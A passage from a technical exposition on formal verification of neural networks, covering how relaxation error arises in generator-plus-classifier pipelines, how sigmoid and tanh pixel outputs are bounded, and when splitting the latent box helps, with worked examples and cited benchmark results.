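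A verifier that uses linear bounds avoids this loss in the affine layers. To save time, some methods use interval bounds for the limits l and u of each ReLU's input. This brings the loss back and, according to *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026), makes the relaxation of the whole network significantly weaker.

### Relaxation errors that start in the decoder

With good limits, what remains is the error from unstable neurons. In the backward pass, suppose unstable neuron j has coefficient Aⱼ in the bound on the margin, and let gⱼ be the largest gap between the ReLU and the line that replaces it. The final bound then satisfies

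looseness ≤ Σ |Aⱼ| gⱼ,

where the sum runs over every unstable neuron in the composed network. A decoder neuron enters this sum in the same way as a classifier neuron, and its coefficient combines every path from that neuron through the pixels to the margin.

There are many of these paths. With Geng and colleagues' kernels, one value in the 12 by 12 grid affects 4 by 4 values in the next grid, 10 by 10 in the one after, and 22 by 22 pixels of the image. If that value comes from an unstable ReLU, the relaxed decoder can raise or lower it slightly without changing z. This shifts all 484 pixels together, in a pattern the controller may be sensitive to. An unstable neuron in a dense layer can shift the whole image. Going by the layer sizes, the decoder has about 21,300 ReLUs and the controller about 9,900.

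The pixel-distance specification makes fewer neurons unstable. Mao and colleagues cite a finding that only about 1 per cent are unstable for the networks and radii that researchers usually test. A latent box wide enough to visibly thicken fog or turn a head has to move many of the decoder's neurons a long way, so more of them will cross zero. How many more surely depends on the decoder and the box. The bounds on the pixel outputs also loosen, because a sigmoid or tanh needs its own relaxation.

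### A curved set of images

The images that a decoder produces from a two-dimensional box form a surface of at most two dimensions in a space with one dimension per pixel. The surface bends wherever a ReLU switches. A convex region contains the line segment between any two of its points, so a convex region that encloses the surface has to fill in the bends.

Two pixels and one latent number are enough to see the damage. Let z lie between −1 and 1, and let

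x₁ = ReLU(z) and x₂ = ReLU(−z).

As z rises from −1, a bright spot fades out at the second pixel, and after z = 0 it reappears at the first. The two pixels are never lit together. Suppose the margin is

m = 0.3 − x₁ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

which equals 0.3 minus the smaller of the two pixels. The true margin is 0.3 for every z. Any convex region that contains the images (1, 0) and (0, 1) also contains their average (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is −0.2. Backward substitution does no better. All three ReLUs are unstable, and the best slope for the lower line of the classifier's ReLU is 1/2, which leaves 0.3 − x₁/2 − x₂/2. Putting in the upper lines (z + 1)/2 and (1 − z)/2 gives −0.2 for every z. At z = 0 the two decoder neurons account for the whole error of 0.5.

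Each ReLU's relaxation is convex, so if two real runs through the decoder satisfy all the constraints, their average does too. Therefore, when the limits l and u on each ReLU's input come from the same relaxation, no choice of slopes can raise the bound above the classifier's true margin on an average of two generated images.

Mirman and colleagues made this argument in 2020 with a photograph of a head and its mirror image, whose pixel average is a double exposure that the generator would never produce. A classifier may well give the right answer on the double exposure too, so the argument doesn't prove that convex methods must fail, but their experiments suggest that they usually did. They took 100 pairs of celebrity photographs with matching attributes, such as baldness, and asked for what fraction of the latent segment between the two encodings a detector gave the same answer. The decoder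 had 74,128 neurons and the detector 24,676. HZono, a fast convex relaxation, could not prove anything.

The more precise relaxations needed too much memory for those networks. Mirman and colleagues tried two of them, Zonotope and DeepZono, on MNIST digits with a decoder of the same size, but these proved nothing either. Zonotopes are star sets whose variables are constrained only to lie between −1 and 1. An exact method, which tracks the true curve as a chain of straight segments and cuts them wherever a ReLU switches, settled every MNIST pair but often ran out of memory on the celebrity networks. Mirman and colleagues' own method, ApproxLine, replaces short neighbouring segments with boxes and keeps the rest exact. It bounded the average fraction to within 0.002 in under 30 seconds.

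They also explain why the exact method has more trouble with decoders than with classifiers. Earlier work found that the number of segments stays manageable in classifiers, but a decoder's output is highly non-convex, and they expect better generators to produce more segments.

These results are six years old, and the three relaxations were run without optimising their slopes or splitting the segment. The segments were also long, running from one photograph to another. A convex region may fit a short piece of the same curve well, because a short piece is nearly straight.

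### Normalisation, products and attention

Some decoders contain layers that are neither affine nor applied to each number separately. The most common is layer normalisation, which replaces each value xₖ in a layer with (xₖ − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's values. Group normalisation does this within groups of channels. Both μ and σ change with the latent vector, unlike the fixed numbers in batch normalisation.

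*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that multiplying all the inputs to a normalization layer by the same factor leaves the output essentially unchanged. Suppose the inputs are s and −s, with s between 1 and 3. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is s, so the output is always (1, −1). But a verifier that bounds the numerator and the denominator separately finds only that the first output lies between 1/3 and 3. Fog lowers contrast, which is roughly this kind of rescaling, so the layer may cancel much of the fog's effect in the real network while the bounds get wider.

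*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that no output of a layer normalisation over d values can exceed √(d − 1) in size, whatever the input, which limits how loose the bounds can get. In the example, this cuts the range to between 1/3 and 1. With 512 values the limit is 22.6, which is seldom much help.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) measured the effect of layer normalization in text classifiers by dropping the division by the standard deviation and keeping the subtraction of the mean. The certified radii became significantly larger, while accuracy was slightly lower on one dataset and slightly higher on the other. With standard layer normalization, the average certified radii in two settings were 0.019 and 0.003, while the known upper bounds on the true radius were above 15.

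Products of two varying quantities cause a different problem. Akinwande and colleagues let the latent vector z control lighting and similar conditions by rescaling and shifting each channel h of a feature map:

(1 + γ(z))·h + β(z).

Here γ and β are affine functions of z, and h depends on the physical state. If both the state and z vary, the verifier must bound a product. The standard tool is the McCormick relaxation. For a between a₁ and a₂ and b between b₁ and b₂, the product (a − a₁)(b − b₁) can't be negative, which gives

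ab ≥ a₁b + b₁a − a₁b₁.

The other corners of the rectangle give one more lower plane and two upper planes. The true product is at most (a₂ − a₁)(b₂ − b₁)/4 above the higher of the two lower planes. If the scale 1 + γ runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and h from 0 to 2, this gap is at most 0.2. But a backward pass carries only one lower plane, and a single McCormick plane can be off by (a₂ − a₁)(b₂ − b₁), or 0.8 here, at the corner opposite the one that defines it.

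Attention layers, which many newer image generators use, combine several of these difficulties. They multiply two sets of features to get scores, use exponentials and a division to turn the scores into weights that sum to 1, and multiply the weights by a third set of features. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* considers two cases for the margin between attention scores in a Transformer's first layer. If only one position in the input varies, the margin is a concave function, so its minimum over the input box lies at a corner, and the verifier can check every corner in up to about 16 dimensions. If all positions vary together, the margin is a quadratic that curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, and the verifier has to relax it, though the paper reports that its relaxation is tight in practice. Changing the latent vector normally changes every position of the feature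 map at once, so a decoder would fall into the second case.

### Locating the looseness

Most of these arguments say that bounds can loosen, without saying how much of the looseness in a real system comes from the networks. Geng and colleagues' comparison of network error with physics error gives an answer for their four control tasks. It rests on three tubes, a tube being the sequence of state ranges over 20 steps. The "true" tube covers 4,096 simulated trajectories. The second takes the controller's actions from a dense grid of inputs, such as 64 by 64, so that nearly all its error comes from the physics. The third is the verifier's own. If W is the average width of a tube, the networks' share of the excess is

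η = (W_verifier − W_physics) / (W_verifier − W_true).

The first two tubes are computed from samples, so they are not sound and are used only for this comparison. The rows below give the width of the starting box as a percentage of the full range of starting states.

| Starting box | CartPole | MountainCar | Pendulum | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 38% | 46% | 62% |
| 3% | 68% | 92% | 80% | 84% |
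| 10% | 96% | 89% | 83% | 84% |

Each entry averages only three or four boxes, and the standard deviations in the first row range from 10 to 35 percentage points. The rise from the first row to the second is clear in every task, but the differences between the second and third rows are mostly small.

A share can be large when the total is small, so the absolute widths also matter. On CartPole, MountainCar and the braking task, the physics alone widened the true tube by median factors between 1.01 and 1.47, and the verifier's full calculation widened it by factors between 1.03 and 7.8. But on Pendulum, the physics alone widened the tube by a factor of 4.6, and the networks added most of the rest, for a total factor of about 18.6.

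The growth with box size is expected with ReLUs. Halving a small box roughly halves the number of neurons whose input can cross zero, and halves the gap at each one that still does. The relaxation error therefore falls by about a factor of four, while the true output range halves. On the 1 per cent boxes the images hardly change, and Geng and colleagues describe the relaxation there as almost exact.

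They conclude that the bounds on large boxes are loose mainly because of the decoder that stands in for the camera. Their measurement doesn't quite show this, because η covers the decoder and the controller together. The decoder is the more likely cause, since it has three-quarters of the activations and comes first, so its errors pass through everything after it. One could separate the two by bounding the controller over a fine sample of the images the decoder actually produces and measuring how much of the excess remains.

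## How are sigmoid and tanh pixel outputs bounded?

A decoder's last affine layer can output any real number, but a pixel has to lie in a fixed range, usually from 0 for black to 1 for white. Most image generators therefore pass each of these numbers through a sigmoid,

σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)),

which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Others use tanh, which rises from −1 to 1, and rescale the pixels afterwards. Neither curve is ever completely flat, so training can still correct a pixel that is far too dark. Both are S-shaped: bounded, increasing, and with one inflection point, at v = 0, where the curve stops bending upwards and starts bending downwards.

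Tanh is a scaled and shifted sigmoid, tanh(v) = 2σ(2v) − 1, so linear bounds on the sigmoid convert to linear bounds on tanh. If σ(w) ≤ aw + b for every w between 2l and 2u, then tanh(v) ≤ 4av + 2b − 1 for every v between l and u. Lower bounds convert the same way. A generator that ends in tanh and rescales its pixels to run from 0 to 1 computes σ(2v), which makes it a sigmoid generator with doubled weights in its last layer. The rest of this section therefore covers only sigmoids.

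### A sigmoid in the middle of a network

A sigmoid at the end of a network adds almost no work for a verifier. If a detector reports a face when σ(v) > 0.5, the condition is equivalent to v > 0, so the verifier can bound the input v and ignore the sigmoid. If the output value itself matters, as with a braking command between 0 and 1, bounds l and u on v give bounds σ(l) and σ(u) on the output, which are exact if l and u are.

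Each pixel of a generated image also gets an exact interval this way, but bounding the classifier that follows requires the relations between pixels, so the verifier has to propagate linear bounds through the sigmoids.

The generator has one sigmoid for every pixel value, so 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. In Wu and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the hidden layers of the generator and classifier together have between 264 and 592 ReLUs, so most of the activations in the composed network are sigmoids. Unlike a stable ReLU, a sigmoid is curved everywhere and adds some error whenever its input varies.

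### Two lines for one pixel

Each line is either a chord or a tangent. A chord joins the two ends of the curve, (l, σ(l)) and (u, σ(u)). A tangent touches the curve at one point and has the same slope there. The location of the interval determines which of them stays above the curve and which stays below.

| Interval of v | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| Left of 0 (u ≤ 0) | chord | tangent at any point of the interval |
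| Right of 0 (l ≥ 0) | tangent at any point of the interval | chord |
| Across 0 (l < 0 < u) | tangent through the left end, or chord | tangent through the right end, or chord |

Left of the inflection point, the curve bends upwards, so it lies below its chords and above its tangents. For v between −3 and −1, the chord and the tangent at −2 both stay within 0.045 of the curve. Right of the inflection point, the curve lies above its chords and below its tangents, because σ(−v) = 1 − σ(v).

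Of the tangents that lie below the curve, the one at the interval's midpoint leaves the smallest area between the line and the curve. The area under a line over an interval is the line's height at the midpoint times the interval's length. No tangent below the curve can be higher at the midpoint than the curve itself, and the midpoint tangent reaches that height.

An interval across 0 takes more work because the curve bends both ways. For the upper line, start at the left end of the curve and find the line through it that touches the curve at some point d to the right of 0. This means solving

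σ′(d) = (σ(d) − σ(l))/(d − l),

where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. There is no closed formula for d, but a binary search finds it quickly. If d lies beyond u, the interval ends before the curve has bent over far enough, and the chord is the upper line. The test is whether the curve at u is steeper than the chord. For v between −3 and 0.5, the chord has slope 0.164 and the curve at 0.5 has slope 0.235, so the chord stays above. The lower line follows by symmetry from the right end.

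The touching point of a tangent can be chosen, much as the slope of a ReLU's lower line can. In the crossing case, every tangent that touches between d and u is a valid upper line. A tangent that touches between 0 and d falls below the curve at the left end, so it is unsound. A program that searches for good touching points must therefore keep them within the allowed range.

### Two pixels that move in opposite directions

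Let z lie between −1 and 1, let the pixels be

x₁ = σ(2z) and x₂ = σ(−2z),

and let the margin be x₁ + x₂ − 0.6. Since σ(−v) = 1 − σ(v), the pixels always add up to 1 and the margin is 0.4 for every z.

Both sigmoid inputs run from −2 to 2, so each pixel lies between 0.119 and 0.881. If the verifier keeps only these intervals, the margin lies between 2 × 0.119 − 0.6 = −0.36 and 2 × 0.881 − 0.6 = 1.16, so the verifier cannot determine the margin's sign.

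For the lines, the interval crosses 0, and the search gives d = 0.917, where the slope is 0.204. To three decimal places, the two lines are

0.473 + 0.204v ≤ σ(v) ≤ 0.527 + 0.204v.

Substituting v = 2z for the first pixel and v = −2z for the second makes the terms 0.408z and −0.408z cancel. With unrounded lines, the margin lies between 0.345 and 0.455, which proves that it is positive. The lines are looser than the interval for each pixel on its own, since they allow values from 0.065 to 0.935. They still bound the margin more tightly because they keep both pixels as functions of the same z.

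The rounded lower line is invalid because at v = 2 it gives 0.881, which is above σ(2) ≈ 0.8808. A verifier has to round each line away from the curve, for example to 0.472 + 0.204v and 0.528 + 0.204v, which here loosens the bounds by about 0.001 at each end.

The vertical distance between the two lines is 0.055, which in this example equals the looseness of the margin. The distance grows quickly with the width of the interval, from 0.009 for v between −1 and 1 to 0.20 for v between −4 and 4. A latent box that moves many pixels from nearly black to nearly white is therefore much harder to bound tightly than one that only changes their shade slightly.

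### Which lines are tightest?

With ReLUs, the lines that leave the smallest area between them and the curve did not always give the best bound on the margin. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, found the same for sigmoids. They ran three existing tools, which choose lines by different rules, on 20 sigmoid classifiers and compared the average pixel radius each could certify for 100 images. VeriNet, which minimises area, certified the largest average radius on 13 networks and DeepCert did on the other seven, and the two never differed by more than 3 per cent.

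Their two-sigmoid example shows why a smaller area can give a worse bound. The following margin behaves almost identically, with bounds within 0.015 of theirs:

m = 7σ(z₁ + z₂) + σ(z₁ − z₂) − 1, with z₁ and z₂ between −1 and 1.

Both sigmoid inputs again run from −2 to 2, and the true minimum of m is 0.334, at z₁ = z₂ = −1. The smallest-area lines give a lower bound of −0.075, which is too low to prove that m is positive. Tangents at the left end of each curve enclose far more area but give a lower bound of 0.164, which does prove it. Using the endpoint tangent for the first sigmoid and the smallest-area line for the second raises the bound to 0.307. Zhang, Wu and colleagues' search for the best lines reaches the same value on their network.

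The reason is that the worst case occurs at z₁ = z₂ = −1. The first sigmoid's input there is −2, where the endpoint tangent touches the curve. The smallest-area line is 0.055 too low at that input, and multiplying by the weight of 7 gives a loss of 0.38. The second sigmoid's input is 0, where the smallest-area line is 0.027 too low and the endpoint tangent is 0.171 too low. The best line for a pixel thus depends on the pixel's value in the worst image for the classifier, which no rule based on one neuron at a time can take into account.

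Zhang, Wu and colleagues can guarantee the tightest result in two cases. For a network with one hidden layer, they search over the touching points by gradient descent. For deeper networks, they use an upper line that is exact at u and a lower line that is exact at l. They prove that these lines are the best possible if all weights after the first layer are non-negative and each input's weights in the first layer share one sign. In these cases, their tool NeWise certified radii up to 251 per cent larger than its competitors'. On convolutional networks, where the guarantee does not apply, the largest gain was 122 per cent.

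Those are the largest gains, not typical ones, and they come from classifiers with sigmoids in the hidden layers and pixel-distance specifications. A composed network meets neither condition. It has many layers, and an ordinary classifier mixes positive and negative weights, as it must to respond to contrast. The search over touching points still applies and stays sound at any depth, but it no longer guarantees the optimum, because the problem stops being convex beyond one hidden layer. The extra computation is the same as for ReLU slopes.

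### Several pixels at once, or several pieces per pixel

Methods that choose better lines still relax each sigmoid separately. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk et al., 2021) relaxes small groups of neurons together, usually three to five. It first encloses each group's possible inputs in a region defined by limits on the inputs and on their sums and differences, which takes 26 inequalities for three neurons and 242 for five. It then cuts the region into pieces on which each activation has tight linear bounds, bounds the outputs on each piece, and computes a convex region around all of them. The inequalities describing this convex region are added to a linear program with those for the rest of the network.

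In the two-pixel example, one of the input constraints is v₁ + v₂ = 0. Every pair of outputs therefore satisfies x₁ + x₂ = 1, and so does every point in their convex hull. An exact joint relaxation would therefore give the exact margin of 0.4.

Computing such regions exactly is NP-hard in general, so PRIMA approximates them in polynomial time. The number of possible groups is also a problem for an image layer, since 784 pixels form 80 million groups of three and 3,072 pixels form 4.8 billion. PRIMA divides each layer into sets and, within each set, picks groups that overlap only a little. Two pixels in different sets never share a group, so PRIMA adds no joint constraint on them.

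Müller and colleagues report that PRIMA verified up to 30 per cent more images than earlier methods on sigmoid networks and up to 34 per cent more on tanh networks, compared with 14 per cent more on ReLU networks. When Wu and colleagues ran it on four sigmoid digit classifiers from the same benchmark, it verified between 52 and 65 of 99 images on each, with an average time of 100 to 198 seconds per verified image. Neither group tested the method on a generator's pixel layer. PRIMA's regions are convex, so they cannot exclude the average of two generated images.

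Excluding such averages requires a region that is not convex. A many-piece bound provides one by following the curve with several short segments on each side, and enough segments make the error arbitrarily small. However, the solver must then determine which segment each sigmoid is on, as well as which case each ReLU is in. Zhang, Wu and colleagues reject the approach for layer-by-layer propagation because the number of constraints grows exponentially from layer to layer.

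Wu and colleagues gave every sigmoid in a composed generator and classifier an upper and a lower bound, each made of two or three evenly spaced segments. They passed the result to Marabou, a verifier that can split ReLUs into their cases. They tested the method on sheared MNIST digits, with six pairs of generator and classifier, 100 images per pair and 20 minutes per query. They measured the largest latent radius δ that the method could certify, averaged over the images.

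Bounding each sigmoid with two segments certified a smaller average δ than using one plain pair of lines on five of the six generator-classifier pairs, with Marabou splitting the ReLUs in both cases. On the pair with the largest generator and classifier, the plain lines certified an average δ of 0.116, two segments 0.105 and three segments 0.098. On the pair where two segments helped, the average rose from 0.106 to 0.109. Three segments beat two on only one pair. The differences are small compared with the variation between images, but they don't suggest that adding segments to all 784 sigmoids is worthwhile. Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra segments add to the solver's work without excluding many spurious counterexamples. Their own method adds segments only where a spurious counterexample shows they are needed, and it certified a larger average δ on every pair.

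A verifier that chooses its bounding lines only once cannot make further progress if those lines fail to prove the property. α,β-CROWN proved 29 of 35 sigmoid problems from the 2021 verification competition. Wu and colleagues note that it never reached the five-minute time limit on any of them, which they take to mean that it could make no further progress on the other six. Shi and colleagues, continuing this line of work, have since added splitting on a sigmoid's input to α,β-CROWN, which gives it a way to continue.

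### Replacing the sigmoid by a clamp

One can also avoid the curve altogether. A clamp leaves v unchanged between 0 and 1, replaces anything below 0 by 0 and anything above 1 by 1. It keeps pixels in range and is piecewise linear, since

clamp(v) = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1).

A verifier that is complete for ReLU networks is also complete for a generator that ends in a clamp, with no new rules. The clamp adds no error for pixels whose inputs stay between 0 and 1 over the whole latent box, or for pixels that stay fully black or fully white.

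The two can be compared on the earlier example by replacing σ(v) with clamp(0.5 + v/4), which has the same height and slope at v = 0. With v between −2 and 2, the input to the clamp runs from 0 to 1, where the function is linear, and the lower bound on the margin is exactly 0.4, compared with 0.345 for the sigmoid. With v between −4 and 4, the input runs from −0.5 to 1.5 and crosses both corners. The best pair of lines is then 0.33 apart, and the lower bound falls to 0.067, while the sigmoid gives 0.201 over the same range. The clamp therefore gives a better bound for pixels that stay within its linear range, but can give a worse one, in a single pass, for pixels that go from black to white. For those pixels, the clamp's advantage is that splitting the ReLUs removes the error completely after finitely many cases, whereas a sigmoid remains slightly curved on every piece.

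Replacing σ(v) with clamp(0.5 + v/4) in a trained generator changes each pixel by up to 0.119, with the largest change at v = ±2. Letting each pixel vary by that much would keep the guarantee for the original generator, but this pixel box is eight to ten times as wide as those in the standard digit benchmarks. It makes more sense to train the generator with the clamp from the start, then check that its images still match the real ones. Training may be harder, because a pixel gets no gradient through the clamp when its value before clamping is out of range.

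There is some evidence that generators that end in a clamp can be good enough. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, an earlier version of the study of four control tasks, used a clamp at the end of the decoder for all three tasks it covered. In the later version, Geng and colleagues describe a sigmoid output for CartPole, MountainCar and Pendulum and a clamp for the braking task, but their list of layers gives the clamp for all four, so it is uncertain which activation produced the widths reported for the first three tasks. They also did not train the same decoder with both endings, so they did not measure how much a clamp tightens the bounds on a full-sized image or how much it reduces image quality.

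## When does splitting the latent box help?

When a single pass of linear bounds gives a negative lower bound, the usual next step is branch and bound. The verifier divides the problem into parts, bounds each one, drops those whose lower bound is positive, and divides the rest again. Every part must have a positive lower bound for a proof, because the bound for the whole problem is the smallest of the bounds for the parts. Verifiers also test points in each part as they go, since a single latent vector with a negative margin is enough for a refutation.

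Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that several earlier verifiers were special cases of branch and bound. The verifiers differed in how they computed bounds, which part they processed next, and how they divided it. A verifier can cut the input set into smaller boxes or split one ReLU into its active and inactive cases. In a composed network, the input set is the latent box.

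Splitting the latent box tightens the bounds throughout the network. Some ReLUs no longer cross zero on the smaller box, so they become linear and add no error. For the rest, the limits l and u move closer together, which brings the bounding lines closer to the curve. The same happens at the sigmoids.

### One latent number

Let z lie between −1 and 1, and let the margin be

m = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) − 0.5z + 0.1.

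The first two terms add up to |z|, so the smallest margin is 0.1, at z = 0. Both ReLUs are unstable. With lower lines az and −bz, the bound is

m ≥ (a − b − 0.5)z + 0.1,

and its minimum over the box is 0.1 − |a − b − 0.5|. If the verifier only uses slopes of 0 or 1, then a − b is −1, 0 or 1, and the best lower bound is −0.4.

If we now split the box at 0, the first ReLU passes z through on the right half and the second outputs 0, so m = 0.5z + 0.1. On the left half, m = −1.5z + 0.1. Both are linear, and the lower bound is exactly 0.1 on each half.

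Optimising the slopes gives the same result without a split. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the coefficient of z is zero and the bound is 0.1 over the whole box. Slope optimisation is usually worth trying first, because it adds a few passes to one problem, whereas each split adds another problem.

Adjusting the slopes isn't always enough. For the earlier generator with two pixels that are never lit together, the lower bound stayed at −0.2 whatever the slopes. Splitting the latent box at z = 0 raises the lower bound to the true margin of 0.3 on both halves. The images from each half lie on a straight line, so a convex region can contain them without including any others.

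The position of the cut matters too. Cutting the first example at z = 0.5 settles the right part, but both ReLUs are still unstable on the left part, where slopes of 0 and 1 give a bound of at best −0.15. Most verifiers cut boxes in the middle, which in this example happens to be where the function bends.

### The number of boxes

Dividing each of d latent coordinates into k parts makes k^d boxes. The k we need depends on how loose the first bound is. Halving every side of a small box cuts the relaxation error by a factor of about four, so dividing each side into k parts cuts it by a factor of about k². If the first bound is too low by 1.5 and the true smallest margin is 0.1, k = 4 is just enough, because it reduces the error to about 1.5/16 ≈ 0.094, which is just below the margin. That takes 4 boxes with one latent coordinate, 16 with two, 256 with four, 65,536 with eight, and 4.3 billion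 with sixteen.

In the CartPole runs of Geng and colleagues, one forward+backward bound on the generator and controller took about 0.04 seconds. At that speed, bounding 65,536 boxes takes 44 minutes and bounding 4.3 billion takes more than five years. Verifiers can bound many boxes in parallel on a GPU, but this only lets them split a few more coordinates, since each one multiplies the number of boxes by four.

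Published studies of latent splitting have used few latent coordinates. Mirman and colleagues used one, and Katz and colleagues used two, along with two state variables. Geng and colleagues use a conditional GAN with two latent coordinates as a baseline, but their own generator has none, so they split only the physical state, which has two or four dimensions. Wu and colleagues' generators have eight latent coordinates, but the verifier split ReLUs instead of the latent box.

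On this evidence, splitting seems practical in four dimensions only when the bounds are already fairly tight. It may be possible in eight if a few coordinates account for most of the change in the image, because branch and bound can divide some coordinates more than others. A coordinate that barely changes the image may never need a cut. With a hundred coordinates, halving each one once gives about 10³⁰ boxes, so splitting is infeasible if most coordinates need a cut.

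Splitting can't make up for poor bounds. Geng and colleagues split a set of CartPole starting states into boxes by halving every dimension. With interval bounds, they checked 132,689 boxes in 800 seconds and certified none of them. With forward+backward bounds, they checked 14,481 boxes and settled 73 per cent of the set.

### Choosing which coordinate to cut

The simplest rule, which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* calls naive branching, is to cut the longest side of the box. It works poorly on a latent box, whose sides usually all have the same length, from −δ to δ. The rule then cuts every coordinate once before it cuts any a second time, even if some of them don't affect the image. With eight coordinates, the first round of cuts makes 256 boxes.

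ReluVal, the verifier that *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced, multiplies the width of each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it, and cuts the input with the largest product. This finds the inputs that move the output most, but those may not be the inputs that loosen the bound. Add a second latent coordinate to the example:

m = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(−z₁) − 0.5z₁ + 2z₂ + 2.1.

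The smallest margin is still 0.1, and slopes of 0 still give a lower bound of −0.4. The gradient is 2 for z₂ and at most 1.5 in size for z₁, and both sides have length 2, so the rule cuts z₂. But m is linear in z₂, so that coordinate adds no error. The lower bound is still −0.4 on the half with the smaller values of z₂, so the cut has not improved it there. Cutting z₁ instead would have proved that the margin is positive.

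Trial splits avoid this mistake. Bunel and colleagues try halving the box along each coordinate, compute a quick lower bound for each half, and keep the cut whose worse half has the highest bound. In the example, cutting z₁ gives 0.1 and cutting z₂ gives −0.4. Each quick bound takes a backward pass, so a box with eight coordinates needs 16 passes, and an image with 3,072 pixel values would need 6,144. The rule therefore suits a latent box much better than a pixel box. The amount of computation it needs on pixel boxes is one reason Bunel and colleagues turned to splitting neurons.

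*Out of the Shadows* (2025) uses a measure of the same thing that takes less computation. It differentiates the size of the computed output region with respect to each input and each neuron's approximation error, then splits the input or neuron with the largest score. This rule did better than the ordinary gradient rule on both benchmarks in the paper's comparison, aircraft collision-avoidance networks and text classifiers.

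### Boxes with both outcomes, and boxes with loose bounds

In Geng and colleagues' control tasks, the aim is to certify as much of the range of starting states as possible in a fixed time. They call each piece of that range a cell. A cell is certified if the verifier proves that its starting states either all meet the requirement or all fail it.

A cell can stay unknown for two reasons. A mixed cell contains some states that succeed and some that fail, so even a tight bound cannot certify the whole cell. A loose cell has the same outcome everywhere, but the bounds are too wide to show it. Splitting has to follow the boundary between success and failure in a mixed cell, and the cut that tightens the bounds most in a loose one.

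To find cells that contain both successes and failures, Geng and colleagues simulate 1,000 trajectories before any verification. They score each trajectory by how well the system meets its requirement, with negative scores for failures, and fit a Gaussian process to the scores. This statistical model predicts the score at any starting state and gives the uncertainty of that prediction. If the predicted score changes sign within a cell, they treat the cell as mixed and split it along the dimension in which the prediction varies most.

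They treat every other unknown cell as loose and use the action-guided rule. For each dimension d, they cut the cell in half and simulate the generator, controller and physics from the centre of each half. The score is the total difference between the controller's actions in the two simulations,

S_d = Σ |C(G(s_t)) − C(G(s′_t))|,

where the sum runs over the 20 time steps, s_t and s′_t are the two simulated states, G is the generator and C the controller. They then cut along the dimension with the largest score. The idea is that if the two halves lead to very different actions, separating them removes much of the range of images and actions that the verifier has to cover in one piece.

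The Gaussian process also determines the order in which cells are verified, starting with those that have a large volume and a predicted outcome far from the boundary. Cells whose predicted sign is uncertain are split without a verifier call. These choices cannot make a certificate wrong, because each verdict still comes from the bounds.

The table gives the percentage of the starting set still unknown when time ran out, averaged over three runs. Every rule had 400 seconds on a CPU for the two-dimensional tasks and 800 seconds for the four-dimensional ones. These limits include the simulations. All five rules used forward+backward bounds and the same ordering, so they differ only in where they cut.

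| Where to cut | CartPole (4 dimensions) | Braking (4) | Pendulum (2) | MountainCar (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every dimension at once | 21.88 | 80.55 | 20.44 | 1.01 |
| Widest dimension | 17.94 | 76.39 | 12.64 | 1.01 |
| Gradient times width | 86.11 | 83.25 | 7.85 | 1.01 |
| Predicted outcome varies most | 63.36 | 60.96 | 4.29 | 1.01 |
| Action-guided | 8.18 | 55.55 | 4.31 | 1.01 |

The main result is the action-guided rule's improvement on CartPole, from 21.88 to 8.18 per cent, over a baseline that cuts all four dimensions at once and so makes 16 new cells each time. The improvement over the widest-dimension rule is smaller but still large, from 17.94 to 8.18 per cent. The action-guided rule was also the only one to certify 90 per cent of the CartPole set within the budget, after 556 seconds. On the two-dimensional tasks, it did about as well as the best alternative. On the braking task,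 more than half of the set was still unknown under every rule.

The gradient rule failed on CartPole because the current camera image shows the cart's position and the pole's angle but not their speeds. The gradient for the cart's speed is therefore zero, and the rule never cuts it. But the speed affects the cart's position in later frames and changes what the controller does there. The action-guided rule cut the cart's speed in 34 per cent of its splits. The rule based only on the predicted outcome cut it in 6 per cent, since the speed hardly affects whether the pole stays up.

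This advantage probably shrinks for a classifier that takes one image. With a single time step, the score is the difference between the outputs at two points half a side apart, roughly half the gradient times the width. The rule would then usually pick the same coordinate as ReluVal's rule, and could make the same mistake with z₂ in the example above. The distinction between mixed and loose boxes also matters less for a classifier. If a latent box contains one misclassified image, the property is false and the search can stop, so only the loose boxes need further cuts.

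### Clipping a box before cutting it again

A bound that fails on the whole latent box can still prove part of it. In the one-latent example, slopes of 0 give m ≥ 0.1 − 0.5z. The minimum of this bound is −0.4, so it fails on the whole box, but it is positive for every z below 0.2. Only the values from 0.2 to 1 remain. Both ReLUs are stable there, and a second pass gives a lower bound of 0.2, so the verifier finishes without a split.

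*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) does this in any number of dimensions. Suppose the bound on a box with two coordinates between −1 and 1 is m ≥ z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.2. Any unproved point must satisfy z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 0.2 ≤ 0. Since z₂ is at least −1, z₁ can be at most 0.3, so the verifier can discard 35 per cent of the box. The calculation takes only a few arithmetic operations per coordinate and gives the smallest box that contains all the unproved points.

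It helps to split the box before clipping it. If we split at z₂ = 0, we only need to keep z₁ up to −0.2 in the half with z₂ between 0 and 1, and up to 0.3 in the other half. Clipping each half separately discards 47.5 per cent of the box, compared with 35 per cent without the split.

Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. Their complete clipping keeps the exact slanted boundary instead of a box, and uses it to tighten the limits of individual unstable neurons. They added both to α,β-CROWN and ran them on benchmarks where input splitting is the usual method. For the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, plain splitting needed 7.15 million parts and took 281 seconds. Relaxed clipping after each cut reduced this to 2.56 million parts and 150 seconds. Complete clipping needed 1.53 million parts but took 169 seconds.

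On a benchmark of networks that stand in for database components, complete clipping halved the number of parts but nearly doubled the time, from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. On one hard control problem, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish within the three-day limit. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours and 2.6 billion parts, and complete clipping took 22 hours and 1.1 billion parts.

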